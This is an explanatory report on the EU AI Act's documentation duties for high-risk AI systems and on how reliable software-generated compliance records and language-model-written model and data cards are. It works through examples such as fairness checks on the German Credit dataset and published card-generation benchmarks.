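# Can automatically generated safety documentation be trusted for high-risk AI systems?

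## What must safety documentation show about a high-risk AI system?

In safety documentation, the maker of a technical system explains what the system is for, what could go wrong with it and what the maker has done about those risks. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have long had to produce it. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) extends this requirement to high-risk AI systems. These are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI systems that serve as safety components of regulated products. The documentation must come from the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

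Writing these files takes a lot of work, and software can now do much of it. Some tools capture evidence records, which are facts stored as events happen, such as a test result or a file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does). Others use a language model to write the prose. The Act's documentation rules make no exception for documents generated in either way, so the provider is as responsible for a generated sentence as for one an employee wrote.

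### Which systems need a file

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which the European Commission's answers to frequent questions group into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or produces the credit score a bank uses to refuse a loan.

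The product route covers AI that works as a safety component of a product EU product law already regulates, if that product needs an outside assessment. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this second group. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law also moved machinery to a list of products whose AI is governed by sector law instead of the Act's own documentation duty.

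Some Annex III systems are not classified as high-risk. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) state that a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see it.

### What the file must contain

The central document is the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to draw up before the system goes on the market and keep up to date afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, its purpose is to demonstrate that the system complies with the Act's requirements and to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess that compliance. A notified body is an independent organisation appointed to assess whether certain regulated products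 meet EU law. If the AI is part of a product that already needs a technical file, a single file covers both.

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the documentation. The nine points on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page cover the system's purpose, version, hardware, design choices, training data, testing, known limitations and risk management. They also cover the standards the provider applied and its plan for monitoring the system after sale. Four of these subjects matter most for safety, and each is based on a separate article about what the provider must do.

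The file needs datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out what the provider must do with the data. It must state its assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, act on the biases it finds, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. They must also suit the place and setting of use. For example, if a customer hires warehouse staff in Portugal, the provider would need to justify a CV-sorting model trained on job applications to London banks.

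Risk management is a process that runs for as long as the system does. The steps on the European Commission's *Article 9* page require the provider to:

- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse
- add whatever monitoring reveals after sale
- adopt risk controls, meaning measures that lower the chance or the severity of a harm

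Under Article 9, the provider must first design out risks where technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and give the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) information and training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this or on what scale, so the provider initially decides both. The testing requirements are stricter, and the provider must define its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before running the tests. A reviewer needs dated records to confirm that order, because a threshold chosen after seeing the results would look the same in the documentation.

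Logging is harder to document in advance, because the logs of a system in use do not exist yet when the provider first writes the file. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Annex IV has no separate heading for logs, which enter the file through the general duty to demonstrate compliance. Before sale, the file can show that the system is able to record events and, at best, include some test output.

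The European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The provider builds some oversight measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out, so part of the documentation concerns how another organisation's staff will behave.

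Annex IV mostly requires descriptions of the system's architecture, its data, its risk management system and its changes over time. The clearest exception is a clause that requires test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", which are records of something that happened. A provider could complete much of the rest with a well-written account, whether or not the underlying work was good.

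### Who reads it, and when

The answer depends on the kind of system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* page sets out the assessment that each must pass before sale:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (hiring, credit scoring, exams and so on) | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied official European standards or common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
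| Biometrics, where such standards are missing or the provider applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Safety parts of regulated products | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, sometimes a notified body |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

For most of the uses that people worry about, only the provider's own reviewers have to read the safety documentation before the system reaches the market. Even embedding high-risk AI in a product does not automatically trigger a check by a notified body, according to the recitals of the Omnibus in the Official Journal of the European Union. Manufacturers can still rely on standards instead where the product's own law allows it.

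Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, have a right to full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, according to the text of Article 74 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must make a reasoned request to see source code. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems, including those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials may enter premises, copy records and question staff, according to the Omnibus text from the Future of Life Institute. Authorities therefore don't have to rely on the documentation alone, but they do have to decide to investigate, and the documentation is the natural place to start.

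Another company may also rely on the documentation. If it turns an existing system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider must normally supply documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes. Errors in the original documentation can then carry over into the new provider's.

### Dates and penalties

None of these duties binds providers of high-risk systems yet. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Omnibus, they apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the regulation's recitals, delays in standards and national preparations made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those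 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

The delay did not change the Annex IV list. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Whether or not the burden is excessive, she seems largely right that the substance of the documentation duty survived.

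Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the "small mid-caps" just above them in size, may give the Annex IV information in a simplified way. If they do, they must use a form that the Commission is required to create, and notified bodies must accept it. The form covers the same elements more briefly, and the system itself must still meet the same requirements.

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* page lists the fines. Giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaching a provider's main obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For small firms and small mid-caps, the cap is the lower of the two figures.

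The information fine applies only to information supplied "in reply to a request". A false sentence in a hiring tool's file therefore does not attract the fine until the provider hands the file over in answer to a request, perhaps years after a language model wrote the sentence. The size of the fine partly depends on whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that never checked its generated text has a weak excuse.

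### Cards, cases and links

Developers and safety engineers already had their own formats for much of this material. A model card is a short, structured document that describes what a trained model is for, how well it performs for different groups, and where it should not be used. A data card describes a dataset's origin, contents, labelling and known gaps. The datasheets that Annex IV requires are similar to data cards. Either card could supply part of a technical file, but neither has room for all of it.

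A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top-level claim might be that a triage tool is safe for adult patients in a staffed clinic. Narrower claims support that one, and each should rest on evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. Unlike a model card, a safety case requires the writer to give reasons for its claims.

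Trace links are recorded connections between items in the documentation, such as a requirement and the test that checks it, or a risk and its control. With good links, a reviewer can find the test result for a requirement, or every requirement affected by a failed test. But a link only records that someone or something connected two items, and the linked test may be a poor test of the requirement. Avionics engineers also use tool qualification, the process of showing that people can rely on a software tool without checking its output each time.

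### A claim and its evidence

Take one sentence from an imagined file for a CV-ranking tool: "The tool shortlists women and men at similar rates."

A statement that a tool shortlists women and men at similar rates is a claim, and the evidence for it would be a test record. For example, the record might show that the provider ran 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men through the tool, which shortlisted 212 of the women and 218 of the men. It would also give the date, the model version and the hash of the test file. A reviewer could then recalculate the rates (21.2% and 21.8%) and decide whether "similar" is a fair description, instead of relying only on the provider's assurance.

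Even when a document reports every test result correctly, its claim about the system may not follow from those results. The test might have used last year's model, or it might have used only applications from graduates when the customer is hiring drivers.

If no such test exists, the sentence is an unsupported statement, meaning that nothing in the document's sources backs it. An unsupported statement can still be true, and the tool may well treat women and men alike. But a language model can write the sentence just as fluently without a test, so readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether a test exists.

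### Five tests for a document

A reviewer can rely on a safety document to the extent that it is accurate, complete, current, traceable to evidence, and informative enough to change the reviewer's decision. The Act does not list these tests, though most have some basis in it. A document can pass some of these tests and fail others, as the CV-ranking tool shows.

Accuracy is the most obvious requirement. If the log shows 112 women on the shortlist but the document gives 212, the document is wrong, and anyone with access to the log can find the error.

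Safety documentation must be complete as well as accurate. Suppose the provider also tested by age and found that the tool shortlisted applicants over 50 half as often as younger ones. A file that reports only the comparison between women and men would be misleading, even if every sentence in it were true. Annex IV partly addresses this by requiring accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. A reviewer who knows the Annex IV list can notice an empty heading, but it is much harder to spot that an unfavourable result is missing from a section that has been filled in.

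A document can also pass both tests when it is written and fail them later. If the provider retrains the model in March, January's shortlisting rates describe a system that is no longer on sale. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the file up to date, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but readers can't tell from the document that the old rates are out of date unless it names the version they describe.

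Traceability lets a reviewer check the other properties instead of assuming them. The example sentence should link to the one test run that produced its figures, not to a folder of reports that might contain it.

Finally, the documentation must give a reviewer a reason to approve the system or to stop it. This is the test a polished document can most easily fail. For example, "The provider regularly assesses the tool for bias" may be accurate, current and linked to a calendar of real assessments. But a provider whose tool shortlists half as many women as men could truthfully write the same sentence, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide.

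## What can software record automatically, and what does that show about training data?

Software can record, without using a language model, which data file a developer used to train a model, how its rows divide between groups and whether the file has changed since. These records are usually more dependable than a written summary of the same facts. But software can't tell what a column of data means, so a person has to specify it. In a credit-scoring example published in April 2026, a check labelled "gender" passes even though the number behind it almost certainly compares two groups of men.

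### From a policy file to a report

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces compliance records while a model trains. Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte, the first author, founded Venturalitica, which develops the software. The other three authors work at a university in Madrid and declare no competing interests.

The system uses OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language), a file format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16 fields for AI systems. They preferred OSCAL to a new format partly because tools for validating OSCAL files already exist. One file can also refer to the AI Act, NIST's AI framework and an international management standard at once.

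A compliance officer begins by writing a policy file. For each check, the file gives a metric, a threshold, a comparison such as "greater than", and whether the software should log a failure, warn the developer or halt training. The OSCAL term for these entries is "controls", but they measure a risk without reducing it, so they are not risk controls in the AI Act's sense.

Several of the added fields help a reviewer. They record the reason for the threshold and the criterion for accepting any remaining risk, and they link the check to an entry in the provider's risk register and to the planned treatment. In the published policy file, the justification for the 0.80 gender threshold is "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)", a rule of thumb from US employment practice under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. A reviewer may well doubt that the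 rule suits European lending, but can at least see where the number came from.

The policy file is in version control with the code, so its history can show whether someone set a threshold before or after seeing the results. *Level 1* of Venturalitica's training course warns engineers not to lower a threshold just to pass. A reviewer with access to the history could spot such a change.

The developer then adds two commands to the training script. One loads the policy and runs the checks. The other starts seven probes, which are small programs that record:

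- the library functions the script calls
- hashes of the data files and of the trained model
- the name and version of every installed software package
- the operating system and graphics card
- processor and memory use
- estimated carbon emissions
- the running of the checks themselves

When training ends, the software writes a results file with the measured value for each check and a finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". For each failed check, it adds a risk entry and an open item in a plan of action. The software also validates the file against NIST's official schema, but this tests only the file's form, so a wrong number in the right field would pass.

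An ordinary program can turn these files into tables, charts and a report. Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle* shows how its product can also use a language model to draft the Annex IV text from the records. The sample text in Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart* gives the age ratio as 0.36, while the record on the same page gives 0.286. This may only be a careless illustration, but anyone who read the text without the record would get the wrong figure.

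### Five checks on a credit-scoring model

The credit-scoring example uses German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loans that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Three checks examine the data before training, and two examine the trained model, a logistic regression.

| Stage | Check | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Class balance | 0.429 | above 0.20 | Pass |
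| Data | Gender ratio | 0.818 | above 0.80 | Pass |
| Data | Age ratio | 0.286 | above 0.50 | Fail |
| Model | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | Pass |
| Model | Gender gap | 0.012 | below 0.10 | Pass |

The two ratios measure disparate impact, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The gender gap, or demographic parity difference, is the difference between the groups' rates of a given prediction.

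The age ratio failed the check by a wide margin. If the policy had set this check to "block", training would have stopped. Instead, the software opened a risk entry and an action item. Reweighting the training data later reduced the gender gap.

Each loan gets the weight P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y), where g is the borrower's group and y is whether the borrower repaid. The weight is below 1 when a combination of group and repayment is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) follows the usual reading of the dataset, in which 109 of the 310 women defaulted. If default were unrelated to sex, the expected number would be 93, because 30% of all borrowers defaulted. Each of those 109 loans therefore gets a weight of 93/109, or about 0.85.

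Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that the gender gap "dropped" to 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, after reweighting. They don't give the starting value, so a reader can't tell how much reweighting narrowed the gap.

The mitigation did nothing about age. The paper acknowledges this and says that a later cycle would deal with it before the system went on sale. But neither of the checks on the trained model concerns age, so anyone who looked only at the model's results would see two passes. In the company's walkthrough, the model also trains on every numeric column, including the borrower's age in years. The open action item is useful because it keeps a record of the failure, which a written summary could easily have left out.

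The trained model's passing results are also weak evidence. In this dataset, 700 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, so a program that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time, which is right around the accuracy threshold. It would also pass the fairness check, because approving everyone would make the gender gap zero.

The class-balance check has a smaller problem. The policy file describes it as requiring the smaller class to make up at least 20% of the dataset, but the software divides the smaller class by the larger one. This dataset has 300 bad loans and 700 good ones, so the smaller class makes up 30%, but the software reports 0.429. The dataset passes on either definition. But if only 17% of the loans were bad, the software would report about 0.205 and the dataset would still pass, even though it wouldn't meet the requirement as written.

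### Two figures for gender

The gender ratio in the table above is 0.818, just over the 0.80 threshold. In the same discussion, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give a breakdown by group with a ratio of 0.787, just under the threshold. They don't explain the difference, but we can work out what each number measures from other descriptions of the same data.

The breakdown gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* reports 109 defaults among 310 women and 191 among 690 men, which give the same percentages. "Positive" therefore means default. A reader who took it to mean approval would conclude that women did better than men, when in fact women defaulted more often.

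The figure of 0.818 comes from a different comparison. Venturalitica's published code uses a column called "Personal status and sex" as the gender column. Its four categories combine sex with marital status, and Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* gives the percentages for each. (The headings for good and bad loans in that table appear to be swapped, since the percentages only yield whole numbers of people if the first column covers the 300 bad loans.) Among the 50 divorced or separated men, 30 repaid, or 60.0%. Married or widowed men had the highest repayment rate, with 402 of 548 repaying, or 73.4%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.818.

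The software seems to have treated the four codes as four genders and compared the groups with the lowest and highest repayment rates. Both groups consist of men.

| What the ratio compares | Rates | Ratio | Above 0.80? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment: lowest and highest of the four codes | 60.0% and 73.4% | 0.818 | Yes |
| Default: "men" and "women" | 27.7% and 35.2% | 0.787 | No |
| Repayment: "women" and "men" | 64.8% and 72.3% | 0.897 | Yes |

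A reader would probably expect a "gender ratio" in lending to mean the comparison in the last row, which the paper doesn't report. All three figures are arithmetically correct, but whether the data pass depends on which one is used.

A figure therefore needs its definition beside it, naming the outcome, the groups, the column they come from and which rate is divided by which. For 0.818, the definition would be something like "share of loans repaid, lowest of four sex-and-marital-status codes divided by the highest". Reviewers who see only "Gender DI: 0.818, PASS" have no reason to object, but few would accept the figure as evidence about gender if they saw that definition.

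### A column that does not contain gender

The table puts "men" and "women" in quotation marks because nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this dataset. According to the note in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the archive that hosts the data, single men share a code with women who were not single. The 310 "women" in the usual count therefore include an unknown number of men.

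The older code list, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository published with the original file, presents that code as female. The OSCAL example followed the dataset's documentation, which was wrong. Its software then copied the mistake into new compliance records, with a hash and a timestamp attached.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data behind fairness research, reports that many studies made the same mistake and kept extracting sex from the combined column even years after the correction. It calls this a "documentation debt". The survey found 35 articles that used German Credit, more than any other dataset except Adult and COMPAS. *First-See-Then-Design* (April 2026) still divides the column into male and female.

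Venturalitica's software makes such a mistake easy because it divides the work between two people. The compliance officer writes "gender" in the policy file, and the engineer tells the software which column that is, a mapping Venturalitica calls a "handshake". Each may reasonably assume that the other has checked whether the column really contains gender, and the software cannot check this.

The age ratio of 0.286 also needs scrutiny. The policy file describes it as a ratio for "raw age", and the code uses age in years, so the software appears to treat each year of age as a separate group. With only 1,000 borrowers, some of those groups must be tiny. Two-sevenths rounds to 0.286, so the ratio could compare an age at which two of seven people repaid with one at which everyone did, although other combinations could also produce it.

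Wider age bands give a very different result. In the five bands that Penn State uses, borrowers aged 25 and under have the lowest repayment rate, at 57.9% (110 of 190), and those aged 60 to 64 have the highest, at 75.0% (21 of 28). The ratio is 0.77, well above the 0.50 threshold. A lender should still look into the lower repayment rate among young borrowers, but the failure that would have halted training probably reflects very small groups more than discrimination by age.

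Venturalitica's own pages also show different results for this dataset. In the sample output on the package's download page, all three data checks pass, while in the quickstart guide only two of three do. A different threshold or age grouping could explain the discrepancy. A reviewer who receives only the result would need the exact policy file and software version to find the cause.

### Checks that run at every release

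*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies the same idea to systems built on language models and extends it to systems already in use. It turns Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail criteria covering where data came from (7), risk management (8), robustness (9), monitoring of outputs (5), human oversight (7) and logging (7). Some checks run before each release, some decide whether the release can go ahead, and some run while people use the system. Each run stores a record under the relevant article.

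The Act often uses terms such as "appropriate levels" of robustness, and software needs a number. Paul and Nandy require the provider to declare the number and record where it came from. Their robustness threshold is

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose a provider claims its system resists 95% of attacks, allows a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 90%. The threshold is 92%. If the provider had claimed 91%, the threshold would fall to the 90% floor. A lower claim makes the test easier, so a reviewer should look closely at how the provider chose the floor.

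They tried the criteria on two commercial systems and compared the results with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. One system was a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. They classify it as high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness. The other writes marketing text and isn't high-risk. The software found all eight issues that the manual audit had found in the chatbot and all four in the text generator. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged. Most of the saving therefore came from automating the collection of evidence, which people still had to interpret.

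This is encouraging, but it isn't a full test of accuracy. Paul and Nandy don't report how many false alarms the software raised, or whether they wrote the criteria before they saw the auditors' findings. The audit was the standard of comparison, so problems that both the auditors and the software missed could not count against the software. The paper's "43/43" coverage figure counts the framework's own criteria, so it doesn't show that those criteria capture what the Act requires. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the failures they report are "gaps relative to our reading" of the law, and that two systems are too few.

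The chatbot looks up passages in a collection of 84,000 documents before it answers, and its owners rebuilt that collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model hadn't changed, and nobody had updated its documentation. A comparison of hashes revealed that the collection had changed at the first rebuild, but the 500 questions were needed to find out that the answers had become worse.

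### Data that another company holds

The chatbot's developers started from a language model that another company had trained, so they had no access to most of the original training data. Paul and Nandy therefore divide the data into three layers, with different checks for each.

The software checks only that the original model's provider has published a summary of the training content, as Article 53 of the Act requires, and that the summary is machine-readable. For the data used to adapt the model, it looks for the source of each example, the people who labelled it and the quality filters applied. For the documents the chatbot looks up, the software records the version of the collection and enough detail to reconstruct what the model received with each question.

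In the chatbot's case, the check on the original model passed because the summary existed, and it would have passed even if the summary had been vague or false. The stated reason for checking only that the summary exists is that the Act makes the original provider responsible for this information and lets the company downstream rely on it. That is a defensible way to divide the legal duties, but it leaves a reviewer with no evidence about the largest body of data behind the system.

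The check on the adaptation data found that a third of the 42,000 expert-written question-and-answer pairs the developers used came from a contractor with no documented quality process. Software can easily detect a gap like this because the field is empty, but a check for empty fields would not detect an invented process description.

The second example from Cilla Ugarte and colleagues has a similar gap. They downloaded a published, already trained model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software recorded a hash of the model and a list of 47 supporting software packages, and ran 37 checks across groups of patients. These records identify the model precisely, but they don't show whose scans it was trained on, which a hospital would need to know to judge whether the model suits its own patients.

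### A shared vocabulary for Annex IV

Records from different tools are hard to compare if each tool uses its own names for things. *AIDOC-AP* (Neumaier, Dam and Kovac, 2026) addresses this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relationships that software can query. It divides Annex IV into 22 requirements and attaches more than 50 questions that complete documentation should answer. The requirement on data has five questions, including how the provider labelled and cleaned the data.

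With such a vocabulary, a regulator could run the same query on a thousand files and list those missing the information. This would make it less tedious to check that files are complete, but it wouldn't help with checking accuracy, since a false description of the labelling fits the vocabulary as well as a true one.

Neumaier and colleagues also used a language model to estimate scores for how well the ontology covers each requirement, but they say they haven't validated the scores against expert judgement. The scores concern whether the vocabulary has a place for the information, and don't measure how well any provider complies.

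### What the records establish about the data

If the hash of the provider's data file matches the recorded hash, the reviewer has strong evidence that the developer used that file. A mismatch may be trivial, since saving a table with different line endings changes the hash. The software also hashes only the files that someone points it to, and a record in an ordinary folder can be edited later unless it is protected, for example by a digital signature.

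Counts are nearly as dependable, if they are read as counts of codes. Software can show that 310 rows in German Credit contain a particular code, but not that those rows describe women, and the file's hash stays the same whichever code list a reader uses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that another column in the original release has its meaning reversed, so that foreign workers appear to make up more than 95% of the borrowers. An automatic summary would report that percentage without a warning, while a person who knew about German banking in the 1970s would probably question it.

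The records can't establish whether the labels are sound either. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that COMPAS, a dataset about defendants in Florida, uses rearrest to stand for committing another crime, but rearrest also depends on where the police patrol. A model could therefore treat every group equally when measured against those labels but unequally when measured against actual offending. No probe in the training script could detect this, because the mismatch arose before the data reached the developer.

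Judging whether the data suit the people affected also requires outside knowledge. The loans in German Credit date from 1973 to 1975, come from one regional bank in southern Germany, and cover only people the bank had already accepted. The policy file labels the smaller class "rejected loans", but the dataset contains none. The people who assembled the sample also deliberately included a large share of bad loans, which is partly why the class-balance check passes. A bank that used these data to score applicants today could produce a perfect set of hashes and still have no good reason to believe that the model suits its customers.

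Software can store the name of a licence, but the name does little to show whether the provider obtained the data lawfully. The UCI Machine Learning Repository offers the corrected German data under a Creative Commons licence, which covers sharing and reuse of the dataset but doesn't show what the borrowers agreed to in the 1970s. According to the repository, someone also transformed the loan amounts by an unknown method before release, so even a careful provider couldn't document every step the data went through.

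Some of this information survives when people write it down at the time. Adult, another popular dataset in fairness research, comes from a US census survey. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that researchers can look up all but one of its variables in the Census Bureau's original documentation. A provider that commissions its own data can ask the people who collect and label it for the same kind of notes, and software can then link those notes to the exact file they describe.

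## How accurate are model and data cards written by language models?

Language models usually get explicit technical facts right when they write model and data cards. They are less reliable on who should use a model, what risks it carries and why its developers chose the training data, and they often add unsupported statements on these topics. In the most recent test, a panel of language models found at least one error in nearly half of the cards. The panel included the model that had written them.

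Researchers have mostly run these tests on public models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. A provider's internal documents may be messier than published research, or tidier if the provider keeps good records of its evidence, so error rates could differ for an Annex IV file.

### From sources to a finished card

The usual pipeline starts with a paper about the model and a README, the text file that introduces a code repository. For each field in a template, software retrieves passages that seem relevant and a language model writes an answer from them. In some systems, another model then edits the answers.

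Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, describe an early system of this kind, CardGen. Its template has 31 questions for a model card and 21 for a data card. CardGen handles each question in five steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. It reads the section headings of the paper and README and picks the sections most likely to help.
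3. It writes a "pseudo answer" from its general knowledge, before it has seen any of the text.
4. The software searches for passages that resemble the pseudo answer and keeps 12 of them.
5. The language model writes the real answer from those passages.

Unsupported statements can start with the search, because the pseudo answer is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the search may favour passages that match it, such as a description of a competing model in the same paper. When Liu and colleagues left out the guess, the score for how well the retrieved passages supported the answer fell from 82 to 75 out of 100 for the summary field, but rose from 46 to 49 for bias, risks and limitations. Guessing first therefore helped with ordinary description and, if anything, slightly hurt the field about risks.

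Finding the right source passage for each field of a card is hard. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matching passages to fields, scoring them against matches that two experts had agreed on. The best model's first match was right 63.5% of the time, and its top five included, on average, just under half of the correct passages. If the search misses the relevant passage, the model writing the card must either leave the field blank or fill it from general knowledge.

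The template can also lead the language model to speculate. CardGen's question about risks covers "known or foreseeable issues", and the model can only identify foreseeable issues by going beyond what the developers reported. Its answer may be a sensible warning, but a reader can't tell whether the developers saw the problem or the language model suggested it.

Editing can also introduce errors. In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, the editing model must condense three drafts into one to three sentences. It could easily shorten "accurate on short English emails" to "accurate on emails", which the source doesn't support.

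Liu and colleagues warn that papers and READMEs may overstate what a model can do. If a card repeats such a claim, checking the card against its sources would not reveal the exaggeration, because the sources make the same claim.

### Generated cards against human ones

Liu and colleagues compared CardGen's output with human writing by giving two annotators eight cards for each of 50 models, one written by a person and seven by different language models. The annotators ranked the cards on five criteria. A card's score is nine minus its rank, so scores range from 1 for last place to 8 for first.

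| Criterion | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |
| Reference quality | 6.13 | 6.75 | 5.40 | 4.28 |
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Objectivity | 2.03 | 7.16 | 6.33 | 5.23 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |

The other four models (two sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna 13B and Mistral 7B) scored below GPT-3.5 on both accuracy and references.

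The human-written cards ranked first on accuracy, though their lead over Claude 3 Opus was too small to be meaningful. They beat every model except Claude 3 Opus on references, and came last on completeness and objectivity. These ranks don't show how many errors each card contained, so even the top-ranked card could have several.

Length probably explains part of the pattern. The human cards in the test set averaged about 700 words, while GPT-3.5 wrote about 4,000, and a longer card has more room for mistakes. Some of the extra length was padding. For example, the question about carbon emissions from training needs only a number or a statement that nobody recorded it, but GPT-3.5 averaged 36 words on it and the smaller Llama 2 model averaged 243.

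The human-written cards were also better than usual. Hugging Face staff had rewritten them, and Liu and colleagues chose them because most developers' own cards were incomplete.

A second test measured faithfulness, or how far the retrieved passages supported the statements in an answer. GPT-4 did the scoring, although it was also one of the seven models being tested. For summaries of results, the models scored between 64 and 86 out of 100. For bias, risks and limitations, they scored between 32 and 71, and all seven scored lower than they had on results.

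GPT-4 also scored whether each answer was relevant to its question, and all seven writers scored above 91 on the risk question. The larger Llama 2 model scored 92 for relevance but 32 for faithfulness, so its text about risks was nearly always on topic but mostly unsupported.

### Completeness and faithfulness

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger test built from 2,541 sets of sources. Each set has a paper, a code repository's README and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. For each set, a pipeline of language models wrote a reference card from all three sources. Ten models then wrote a card from the paper alone.

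One of the measures is completeness:

completeness = |K(generated) ∩ K(reference)| / |K(reference)|

K is the set of non-empty fields. If the reference card has ten non-empty fields and the generated card fills eight of them, completeness is 0.8.

The formula compares only which fields are filled in, not their contents. If the reference card gives the training data as 20,000 CVs and the generated card gives 200,000, the field still counts as complete. An invented answer in a field that the reference card leaves blank doesn't lower the score either. A model can even lose points for leaving a field blank with good reason, if the reference card contains a guess there.

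Three language models separately rated a sample of the cards from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, this time to the original sources. These are the results for model cards:

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.50 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 0.216 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.10 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.97 | 0.734 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 3.80 | 0.644 |
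| Mistral Small 24B | 3.75 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.72 | 0.513 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.49 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 3.38 | 0.127 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. Their main example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rarely made things up but missed 21% of the fields in the reference cards. GPT-5-Mini is a clearer example, as it had the second-highest faithfulness but filled only about a fifth of the fields.

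The table as a whole doesn't show a consistent trade-off between completeness and faithfulness, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on both measures and GPT-5-Nano came last on both. On data cards, the more faithful models generally filled more fields. The trade-off seems to arise when the writer has no evidence for a field, because leaving it blank lowers completeness and guessing risks making the card less faithful.

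The low completeness scores of the four commercial models may also be partly an artefact of the formula, which matches fields by name. All four filled a larger share of fields on data cards than on model cards, while the six open models did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this, but the commercial models may have labelled some fields with names that didn't match.

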